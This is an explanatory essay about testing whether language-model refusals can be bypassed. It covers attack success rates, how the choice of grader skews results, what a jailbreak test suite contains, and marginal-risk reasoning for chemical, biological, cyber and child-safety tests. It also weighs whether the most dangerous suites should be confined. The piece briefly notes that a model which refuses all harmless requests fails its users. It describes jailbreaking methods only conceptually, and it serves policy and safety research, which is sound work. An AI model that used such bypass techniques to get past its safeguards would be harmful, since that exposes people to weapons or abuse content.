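# Testing whether AI refusals can be bypassed, and who should run the most dangerous tests

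## What a refusal-bypass test is and who runs one today

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests the developers consider dangerous or unlawful, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon or with breaking into somebody else's network. Refusals sometimes fail. An input that gets a model to produce what it would normally refuse is a jailbreak, and one that works across a wide range of harmful requests is a universal jailbreak. A refusal-bypass test measures how often a model's safeguards fail when someone deliberately tries to get past them.

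A thorough refusal-bypass test has to include working jailbreaks for requests that would be dangerous to answer. Developers can use the test to find and fix weaknesses, but criminals could use it to exploit them, so people disagree about who should be allowed to run such tests and how much of them to publish.

Refusal training is only one safeguard, a term for any measure that stops misuse of a model. Others include filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards into three groups. System safeguards prevent people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new jailbreaks appear. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes similar layers, from written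 policy through training and testing to enforcement while people use the product.

The layers complicate testing. When a request fails, an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter caught it, the model declined, or the website cut the answer short. The same model may also do well inside a company's product and badly without the company's filters. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the filters, and the developer cannot recall or patch the copies.

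The AI Security Institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tried, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For certain kinds of malicious request, they also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It is therefore more useful to measure how often a model's safeguards fail, and after how much work, than to test whether they can fail at all.

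### How a test runs

Testers begin with seed prompts, which are harmful requests with no attack applied. They send each seed prompt to the model, then apply an attack to it and send the altered version under the same settings, keeping both answers. A grader, either a person or a second model working from written instructions, marks every answer as harmful or not. The testers then compare the share of harmful answers with and without the attack. If they skipped the unaltered prompts, they could not tell whether the attack bypassed the model's safeguards or the model would have answered anyway.

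The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacked requests that yield a harmful answer ÷ all attacked requests

Suppose a tester has 20 seed prompts and five attacks. The tester sends each seed prompt once without an attack and gets one harmful answer, a baseline of 5%. Combining every seed prompt with every attack makes 100 requests, and 18 of them produce harmful answers, so the attack success rate is 18%. But suppose those 18 answers come from 12 different seed prompts. A tester who counts a seed prompt as a success if any attack on it works will report 12 out of 20, or 60%. Both figures are correct, and researchers call both the attack success rate.

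Comparing the 60% with the rate for plain requests is also unfair, because each attacked seed prompt gets five tries and each plain one gets only one. If the tester sent the plain requests five times as well, perhaps three of the 20 would yield a harmful answer at least once, and the fair comparison would be 60% against 15%. Repetition alone can produce a high rate. If every try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, that is about 60% after 90 tries.

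A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing the same request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to a small open-weight model without using any attack. When they sent each request once, none of their three graders counted any answer as harmful. They then sent each request 100 times, and even the grader with the lowest count flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The researchers also read the answers informally themselves and put the figure at about 42%.

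The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of attack. One family of attacks in the same study scored 96.0% under a grader that only checked whether stock refusal phrases were missing, but 2.7% under one that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of 50 final answers from one model merely rephrased the request. The ranking of two other attacks flipped when they changed how many tries each attack got and how those tries were used. The study tested three small models on 50 requests, without repeat runs and with a grader that nobody had independently validated in that setting, so its percentages will not carry over to commercial systems. Still, a 93-point gap between two graders is hard to attribute to noise.

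Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of something broader than the results on the requests tested. Two rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They argue that jailbreak studies commonly do something similar to a drug trial comparing three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as harmful, which requests the testers used, how many tries they allowed and who or what graded the responses.

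A low rate also doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that refused everything would score zero and be useless. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reported Anthropic's advice that testers also measure how often a model rejects harmless requests. The company argued that a flat refusal is itself a failure in conversations about suicide. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* covered another of Anthropic's complaints, that single-message tests may miss what happens over a longer conversation.

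### How a capability evaluation differs

People often confuse refusal-bypass tests with capability evaluations, and this harms decisions about access. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. Testers often reduce or remove the model's safeguards for these evaluations because refusals get in the way. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, which a safety evaluation measures, from its specific capabilities. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that testing an early model without protections can reveal new risks from greater capability, but will not necessarily expose gaps in the protections that the company plans to add.

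Capability evaluations show where refusals are needed, and bypass tests show whether users can get around them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explained that developers who find a model very capable at hacking or biology may respond by making it decline such tasks for the general public. Neither kind of test measures uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model's help than without it. A jailbroken model that knows little chemistry, for example, may give confident but wrong answers.

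A tester can often run a bypass test from an ordinary account, because the test requires the product as customers use it, with the safeguards on. A capability evaluation may require a version that is never released to the public, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed.

Much of the danger in a capability evaluation comes from giving someone access to a capable model with few restraints. Ryan reported that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, had temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. In a bypass test, the danger comes more from the findings. OpenAI warned that exposing a jailbreak that is not yet widely known could speed up misuse. A developer can quickly withdraw a tester's access to an unguarded model, but nobody can withdraw a jailbreak once it is public. The developer can at best patch its own systems, and it cannot patch open-weight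 copies. The risks overlap, however, because a successful bypass of a capable model gives the tester the same dangerous text that a capability evaluation might have produced.

### What a test suite contains

The test suite is the whole package that testers use, and it has six parts:

- the seed prompts, usually sorted by type of harm;
- the attacks, either as finished text or as a recipe for altering any request;
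- the attack code, which applies attacks to many seed prompts automatically or searches for new ones;
- the grader, meaning the written criteria together with any model and scoring threshold that apply them;
- the reference answers, which show what a harmful or an acceptable answer looks like and so allow a check on the grader;
- the recorded outputs, that is, everything the model produced during the test.

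Publishing the suite involves six separate decisions. A seed prompt may reveal only that someone might ask for a weapon. Attack code may work against models its writer never tried. A detailed reference answer in biology could be more dangerous than every attack in the suite, because it contains the information the refusal is meant to withhold.

The type of harm matters as much as the part. Hardly anyone objects to an open test of whether a chatbot will write insults. The disputed tests involve chemical weapons, biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. With chemical and biological weapons, people worry about a rare event that kills very many people. In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. In child safety, a recorded output may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is criminal to make or possess in most countries, so a tester could commit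 an offence by getting the model to produce it.

A model that responds safely to plain requests may still give unsafe answers under attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models and found that attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons and from 5.21% to 14.78% for child sexual exploitation. Their count includes answers that only treat the act as acceptable and give no usable help.

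### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing, before and after release. Business Standard reports that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with manual attacks by specialist teams. Government institutes test under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI says its work with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has included joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse. Developers also contract firms and nonprofits to test their models, and one of these evaluators told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

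Academics have published many of the known attacks, though *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts during good-faith work. Maintainers of open tools such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench put requests and graders online for others to reuse. Hobbyists try attacks at home and post the ones that work, or sell them to a developer's bounty program. These groups overlap and borrow from one another. Maple and colleagues, for example, used attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions.

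### The dispute

The most open position in the dispute is to let anyone download the whole test suite, run it and publish the results. Its supporters point out that nobody can check a safety claim without the test behind it, and that outsiders keep finding flaws that a company's own staff missed. They also distrust letting companies choose their examiners. Longpre and colleagues argued that invitation-only programs leave out many researchers and favour those with connections to the company.

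The opposite position is full confinement, usually for the four disputed categories only. Its supporters argue that these tests should be kept within institutions with oversight, which can vet their staff, secure their machines and be held accountable when things go wrong. They also argue that ready-made attacks save malicious people time and reduce the skill they need, and that publication can't be undone. The scientific argument for secrecy is that developers can train a model on a published test until its score improves, but the model may be no harder to jailbreak in other ways.

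Many options lie in between. Testers can publish their methods and pooled results but share the working attacks only with authorized reviewers, which is roughly what MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, does. They can offer gated access, which limits material to people who meet stated conditions, from completing a click-through form to passing a background check. They can also practise coordinated disclosure, reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. Longpre and colleagues propose that trusted universities or nonprofits, rather than the companies, approve researchers' accounts. They also propose a safe harbor, a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or account bans.

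These proposals can easily be combined. A person could want seed prompts for cyberattacks to be public, attack code to be restricted to approved users, and anything involving child abuse to be kept in a secure facility. Much of the remaining disagreement is factual. People disagree about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already available by other means, and about how many flaws would go unfound if only approved institutions were looking.

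## Judging how much harm a published test could do, category by category

The harm a published test suite could do depends on what its readers can already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual way of reasoning about this, applied to whether developers should release open-weight models. It notes that researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, a model might give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but so might the internet. The paper therefore proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that from existing sources.

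Kapoor and colleagues' procedure has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the existing risk and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that the release adds risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and writes down the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues compared seven published studies of misuse with these steps and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They considered those six insufficient to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong.

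They also rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for years. They rated it as considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had made such images easy for people with no skill to produce and had already led to real cases. For the low cyber rating, they explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are much less safe in 2026 than they were in early 2024.

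### Comparing two attackers

For a test suite, the comparison is between two attackers with the same aim, money and training. One has the published suite. The other has search engines, textbooks, open-weight models and the jailbreaks already in circulation. For each person who might try:

marginal risk = (chance of success with the suite − chance of success without it) × harm if the attack succeeds

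Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year seriously attempt some crime, that 5% of them succeed today, and that publishing a test suite would raise this to 6%. The suite would add one successful crime a year. A publisher might accept that in exchange for better-defended models if the crime is defacing a shop's website, but even one extra release of a contagious pathogen in a century might be too many.

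Leaving open-weight models out of the second attacker's options makes a suite look more dangerous than it is. Kapoor and colleagues noted that users can retrain these models until the refusals disappear, so an attacker who finds one good enough has little need for a jailbreak. A published jailbreak matters most when it works on a closed model that is considerably more capable than any open-weight one, and even then it may not stay useful for long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests to make sure that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work on the company's newest model. Faster patching gives attackers less time to use a published attack, although code that generates new attacks could still work after a patch.

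A jailbreak also adds little when the refusals barely work, because people can get answers just by asking. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test in which an outside firm asked an Amazon model 120 biology questions. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that experts had said it definitely should not answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to mid-2025 models, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards.

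Better safeguards make each working jailbreak more useful to attackers, which complicates the case for open publication. The AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models, so publishing a jailbreak for the harder one would save an attacker far more work.

### Six questions to ask of each category

Hardly anyone can fill in the formula with real numbers. Maple and colleagues instead used a set of questions to decide what to release from the MLCommons benchmark. For each type of harm, they asked how severe it could be, how many people it could reach and whether it was reversible. They also asked whether the content has a lawful purpose, whether attackers are short of information or of material resources, and how skilled the people likely to act on it would be. They judged each type by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm, and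 assumed they could never take back anything they published.

Maple and colleagues explained their answers for only two types of harm. They grouped chemical and biological weapons as "indiscriminate weapons" and described their worst outcomes as catastrophic, difficult to contain and dependent on specialized knowledge. They gave child sexual exploitation equal scrutiny because its content has no lawful purpose. The table below separates the two kinds of weapon and adds cyberattacks, which had no separate entry in their list. Most of its entries are therefore judgements based on the evidence that follows, and readers could reasonably dispute several of them.

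| Question | Chemical | Biological | Cyber | Child safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is the worst realistic harm? | Mass death and injury | Mass death, possibly a pandemic | Anything from petty theft to the failure of a hospital or power grid | Grave and lasting harm to a child |
| How many people could it reach? | Mainly those near the release | Potentially people worldwide, if the agent spreads | Users of many systems at once | Often one child at a time, but with many possible offenders and many copies |
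| Can anyone reverse it? | No, though the agent does not multiply | No, and an outbreak may be hard to contain | Often in part, through patches and backups | No, and copies may keep circulating |
| Does the content have a lawful purpose? | Often, in industry, medicine and emergency planning | Often, in research and medicine | Very often, because defenders do similar work | No |
| Is information what attackers lack? | In part, but the evidence is thin | In part, because they also lack laboratory skill | Often, because working code can be the weapon | Seldom for images, sometimes for text |
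| How skilled are the likely attackers? | Usually trained or organized | Usually trained or organized | Anyone from beginners to states | Many have no special skill |

How much each answer matters depends on the category of harm, so the answers do not add up to a score. A low chance of success might reassure a publisher about website defacement but not about a pandemic. Extensive lawful use might justify some risk in cybersecurity, but it cannot do so for child abuse material.

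### Biological tests

Biology has the worst possible outcome of the four categories, because a contagious agent can reach people the attacker never came near. How much harm a test suite containing a jailbreak could do depends on what would-be attackers lack, which is hard to determine. It could do a great deal if they lack only information, which a jailbroken model could supply, but much less if they mainly lack laboratory skill, equipment and materials.

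Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without language models. All participants got safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. They had to figure out five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

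The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes some hindrance, no effect, and more than a doubling.

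This is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at the completion rates they saw. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded in growing and maintaining cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance (P = 0.059).

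The participants' accounts support the idea that hands-on skill was a barrier. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not be able to spot these errors.

The companies' safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use, were turned off in the trial, so the group using models was in roughly the position of people who had already bypassed them. The comparison group had no language models, whereas a real attacker without a test suite could still download an open-weight one. The trial therefore measured a bigger difference than a published suite would make. For novices using the models in the trial, the trial's figure of 1.4 is more likely to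 overstate the suite's contribution than to understate it.

That conclusion may not hold for other attackers or later models. Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, and they warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. The researchers report that the funders had no authority over the study's design.

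Novices gained far more from language models on tasks done at a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language models. The exact multiplier is uncertain because only ten people worked through the written and multiple-choice questions, some participants had experience prompting models, and a few found questions from two of the sets online. Even a 2.63-fold improvement, the low end of the interval, would be a large gain.

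The two studies are compatible, because mid-2025 models could help a novice answer difficult biology questions without making that person much better at lab work. It is uncertain how far this will hold for newer models, and the best available evidence comes mainly from the companies that sell them.

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "High" in biology and chemistry, its level for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. The company describes this as a precaution. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of four tests, though OpenAI thinks two of those may have become too easy to be useful. On 322 virology troubleshooting questions, Astra scored 55.8%, compared with about 31% for an expert at the 80th percentile. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored 41.4%, compared with 54% for an expert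 at the same percentile. Astra did not exceed the threshold on any of OpenAI's four current tests for the next level, "Critical", which includes helping experts create novel threats. OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its assessment.

Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5 gives only limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons. It has been less confident about its strongest models. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Newer models also seem to give more help. In a virology trial described in *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, people using that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Opus 4.6.

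Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one underlying model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A jailbreak that defeated Fable's extra safeguards could therefore give an ordinary customer abilities that Anthropic tried to withhold. That would probably help an attacker more than bypassing the filters on any model in Hong and colleagues' trial.

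Attackers' skill complicates these judgments. A novice may learn the most from a jailbroken model but be the least able to use that knowledge. A trained biologist can use it but has less to learn, and neither experiment measured how much trained people gain. A publisher who relies on the novice results is in effect assuming that trained people either won't attack or don't need the help.

### Chemical tests

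None of these studies includes a comparable laboratory trial for chemical weapons, and the developers have tested them less. OpenAI concentrates on biology because it considers the potential harm more severe, then uses the biology results to set the level for chemistry too. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic's chemical testing of Mythos Preview involved two experts. Krishna and colleagues gave Amazon's model a 408-question multiple-choice test of hazardous chemical knowledge. It scored 66%, but making a weapon takes much more than recognizing right answers.

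Judging chemical risk from evidence about biology could mislead in either direction. A chemical agent does not reproduce, so an attacker who wants more victims needs more of it and a way to spread it. A chatbot cannot supply materials or equipment, which lowers the marginal risk of a jailbreak. But a novice's failure to assemble DNA or produce a virus is weak evidence about their ability to do chemistry, because the obstacles differ and a model might help more with some of them.

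Many questions about toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. Factory staff need to know which substances are dangerous to combine, and doctors need to recognize and treat poisoning. Requests specific to weapons have far fewer ordinary uses. It seems reasonable to rate the worst chemical outcome as less harmful than the worst biological one, but a publisher should be less confident about the chance of an attack because there is less evidence about it.

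### Cyber tests

A cyberattacker doesn't need a laboratory. If a model writes a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, the user may be able to run it immediately. Information alone is therefore closer to a complete weapon, and many more people could carry out an attack.

Models have also become much better at hacking. Krishna and colleagues found that Amazon's 2025 model knew more about cybersecurity than its predecessor but was no better at practical hacking challenges. It often described a sensible approach and then failed to carry it out. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack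 on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of exploitation. The contrast with Amazon's model does not measure the rate of progress, because the companies and the tests differ. It does make Kapoor and colleagues' low rating from 2024 a poor guide to the risk of jailbreaking a leading model today. They found no evidence at the time that criminals were using open models to automate the search for software flaws, but attackers then had much weaker tools.

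The case for caution is weaker in other respects, partly because defenders often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that asking a model to find vulnerabilities is not necessarily misuse, so a developer has to distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones that may look identical. Android Central reported that at Astra's launch, OpenAI allowed defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws but blocked the creation of exploits, and planned to give trusted users more access later. Some honest security researchers probably lost a useful tool in the meantime. Defenders can also repair many systems after an attack, which makes the harm less permanent than deaths from a pathogen, though a cyberattack on a hospital could still kill people.

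"Cyber" is probably too broad a category for a single decision. Nearly all six questions would have different answers for a suite that tests whether a model will write a fraudulent email and one that tests whether it will attack a power grid. Kapoor and colleagues similarly complained that researchers studying open models often lumped together threats as different as finding software flaws and writing malware. A publisher should divide a cyber suite by the kind of attack before judging its risk.

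### Child-safety tests

Child safety differs from the other three categories because nobody has a legitimate need for a model to produce the content, whereas a virologist may need an accurate answer about a pathogen and a network administrator may need to attack her own system. Maple and colleagues wrote this lack of legitimate need into their grading rules, which make no exception for fiction and tell graders not to assume good intent. Testing still has a lawful purpose, because developers need to know whether their models will produce the content. Child-safety experts also told MLCommons that results for individual systems would help organizations that respond to exploitation.

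Text and image tests carry different risks. A text model might give an adult advice on exploiting a child, and any further harm depends on whether somebody follows it. It might also write sexual material about a child, which is itself harmful. A successful attack on an image model can create CSAM immediately. If the picture shows an identifiable child, anyone who later shares it can harm that child, whatever the tester intended. The MLCommons benchmark covers only text, so its rate of unsafe answers for child exploitation cannot be used as the rate for image generators.

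The two kinds also differ in what offenders already have. Kapoor and colleagues reported in 2024 that people could adapt open image models to make sexual pictures of specific individuals, and that many of these models could run on an ordinary phone or laptop. They concluded that stopping the models' spread was generally not feasible. Their detailed example concerned non-consensual images in general, but they also warned that AI-generated CSAM could overwhelm the police. A determined offender with one of these models would gain little from a published jailbreak for a commercial image generator. Someone unwilling or unable to set up the software might gain much more, because the commercial product requires no setup. The main danger in publishing such a jailbreak may therefore be that it creates new offenders.

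There is less evidence about text. None of these studies measured whether a language model makes an offender more successful at approaching or exploiting a child, so the table's "sometimes" is a guess. The guess matters less in this category than it would elsewhere, because publishing the harmful content would have no legitimate benefit, which makes even a small added risk hard to justify.

### The missing measurement

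None of the studies discussed here measures the harm from publishing a test suite. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compared people who had language models with people who did not. Maple and colleagues measured how often models gave unsafe answers, and OpenAI measured what its model could do and how well it resisted attack. To estimate the effect of publication from any of these results, we would have to assume, among other things, that attackers would find the suite, that its attacks would still work and that the attackers had no equally good alternative.

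Studying the effects of publishing a test suite would probably require the developers' help. They could search their records from before and after its release for attacks matching those in the suite, and check whether the accounts using them had previously tried and failed to get the same kind of answer. They could then compare the results with those for attacks that testers had reported privately. Researchers would still struggle to tell a criminal from a curious student, and they couldn't see activity on privately run open-weight models. A rise in matching attacks after release would show that people were using the suite, but not that anyone had been harmed.

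The lack of such a study is not evidence that publication is harmless, nor does it justify treating every successful jailbreak as a step towards a catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues' advice to write down assumptions is most useful here. A publisher who believes that a suite adds little because attackers already have open-weight models should name those models, say what they can do, and recheck that belief when a more capable closed model comes out.

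## The case for confining the most dangerous tests

Nobody has measured how much harm a published test suite does, so the case for confinement rests on general arguments about dangerous information. People who want to keep chemical, biological, cyber and child-safety tests inside supervised institutions usually make five such arguments. Some are sound but support measures milder than confinement.

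Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared person needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent possibility, even one already in the open literature, because this narrows an attacker's search through countless options.

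A test suite can contain all three kinds of hazard. A reference answer with laboratory steps is a data hazard, and the finding that a certain kind of attack works well is an idea hazard. A ranking of the models that fail most often on weapons questions is an attention hazard, even if anyone can download every model in it. Maple and colleagues publish their weapons results only as a figure pooled across all eight models and don't expect to publish anything more detailed.

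### Nobody can recall a published attack

The simplest argument has three premises:

1. Once a working attack is public, copies will survive whatever the publisher later decides.
2. Developers cannot patch open-weight models that people have already downloaded.
3. A publisher who waits can still publish later.

The conclusion is that a publisher who is unsure whether a release would do severe harm should hold it back.

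Waiting to publish can do much more good than publishing immediately, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a publisher thinks there is a 70% chance that releasing some attack code would do 10 units of good and a 30% chance that it would do 20 units of harm. Releasing it now would do 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit of net good on average. Suppose also that waiting six months would reduce the benefit from 10 units to 9 but reveal which case is true. The publisher would then release the code only in the good case, so waiting would do 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 units of good on average.

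The gain depends entirely on someone learning something in those six months. If nobody does, the publisher faces the same risk for a smaller benefit, and the expected value drops to 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 0.3 units. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to delay while someone studies the risk, but a poor reason to delay indefinitely. Waiting can also do permanent harm if criminals already know about the flaw and the people who could defend against it do not.

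The premise about open-weight models is true but matters less than it appears, because people who can retrain the refusals away have little use for a jailbreak. The bigger worry is that someone could develop an attack on an open-weight model that also works on a more capable closed one. Maple and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks carried over between models in this way.

Holding material back can also attract adversaries' interest. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. But *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that repeating dangerous technical details can do harm even when they are already public, because each citation makes them a little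 easier for everyone to find. The paper deliberately omits such citations.

The argument justifies holding back attack code and detailed reference answers at first, because a mistake with either could be serious and permanent. It gives little reason to hold back a seed prompt that any attacker could write in a minute.

### One careless holder is enough

A second argument concerns how many people hold the material. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group in which any member can act alone and each acts only if she thinks the result will be good for everyone. Some members will overestimate the benefit and others will underestimate it, but the most optimistic member decides the outcome because one person acting is enough. As a result, the group will act too often, even if nobody in it is selfish or biased.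 Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

The arithmetic is the same as for repeated jailbreak attempts. If *N* people hold a dangerous test suite and each has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe to publish, then

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten people hold the suite and each has a 5% chance of misjudging, the chance that at least one misjudges is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With three holders it is 14%, and with thirty it is 79%. If each of the ten had only a 1% chance of misjudging, it would be just under 10%. A publisher can therefore reduce the risk by sharing the suite with fewer people or by choosing more careful ones.

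Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Australia's rabbits. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner to do it. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly thinking they could do little harm, and they destroyed large areas of farmland. One person's misjudgment is worse when nobody can reverse the action, as with releasing rabbits or publishing a jailbreak.

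The 40% figure assumes that the holders make their mistakes independently. Ten testers who attended the same conferences and read the same guidance will tend to be wrong together. If they always agreed, the chance of a wrongful release would be 5%, the same as for one person. The figure for a real group probably lies between 5% and 40%, but nobody has measured it for test suites.

It's also hard to say how many people have the dangerous material. Confining a test suite limits how many people have that file, but a hobbyist with an ordinary account may find the same jailbreak independently. The case for confinement is therefore strongest for material that is hard to recreate, such as an attack that took experts weeks to develop or an answer key written by virologists.

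Even then, the curse doesn't show that the holders must be institutions. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the people involved share their reasoning, defer to an existing authority or hold a majority vote. If ten holders with independent 5% errors voted, the chance that six or more would wrongly favour publication is about three in a million. Shared blind spots would make the real chance much higher, but a vote would still greatly reduce the danger from a lone optimist, though not from theft or carelessness. If ten accredited institutions each had an independent 5% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would also be about 40%, so accreditation helps only if it makes each holder less likely to leak or keeps the number of holders small.

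Requiring unanimous approval can also block a useful release, for the same mathematical reason. If ten reviewers must all approve a publication that would do good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one vetoes it is again about 40%. A consortium that requires unanimous consent therefore makes wrongful releases less likely but wrongful vetoes more likely. That may be sensible for a pandemic pathogen, where a wrongful release would do far more harm than a wrongful veto, but it's harder to defend for a test of phishing emails.

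The main objection to the argument from the curse is that dissenters acting alone have caused much of what people now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, for this reason, it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their advice. They reply that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought it back towards the right level. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that societies still discourage independent action, and that people who want to stop an action should point to specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule.

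Conferences and universities reward AI testers for publishing, while account bans and legal threats discourage them, so it's unclear whether testers as a group publish too much or too little. The essay's advice is good for anyone publishing under these pressures. The warning that "someone might misuse this" applies to nearly everything, but other people can check a claim that a particular attack gets a particular model to give accurate pathogen advice.

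### Developers can train on a published test

The third argument, a scientific one, is that training on a published test can raise a model's score without making it more resistant in general. Developers may do this by accident when they collect text from the web. On this argument, a test has to stay private if people rely on its score to make real decisions.

The most detailed evidence comes from McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They studied 26 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 ways to prevent this. They also scored each benchmark on five qualities, including longevity, meaning how well its makers had protected it against losing its value over time. Twenty-four of the 26 scored 28 or less out of 100 for longevity, including six that scored zero.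 The other two were AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, which scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, which scored 52.

These scores measure how much a benchmark's makers reduced the risk of failures, not how long the benchmark will last. The reviewers gave every possible failure a severity between 0 and 1, and assumed it would happen unless the benchmark's makers had done something to prevent it. For example, they gave a severity of 0.8 to letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like. AILuminate restricts this, which the reviewers thought made the failure 70% less likely. That cut the risk from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earned the difference, 0.56 points.

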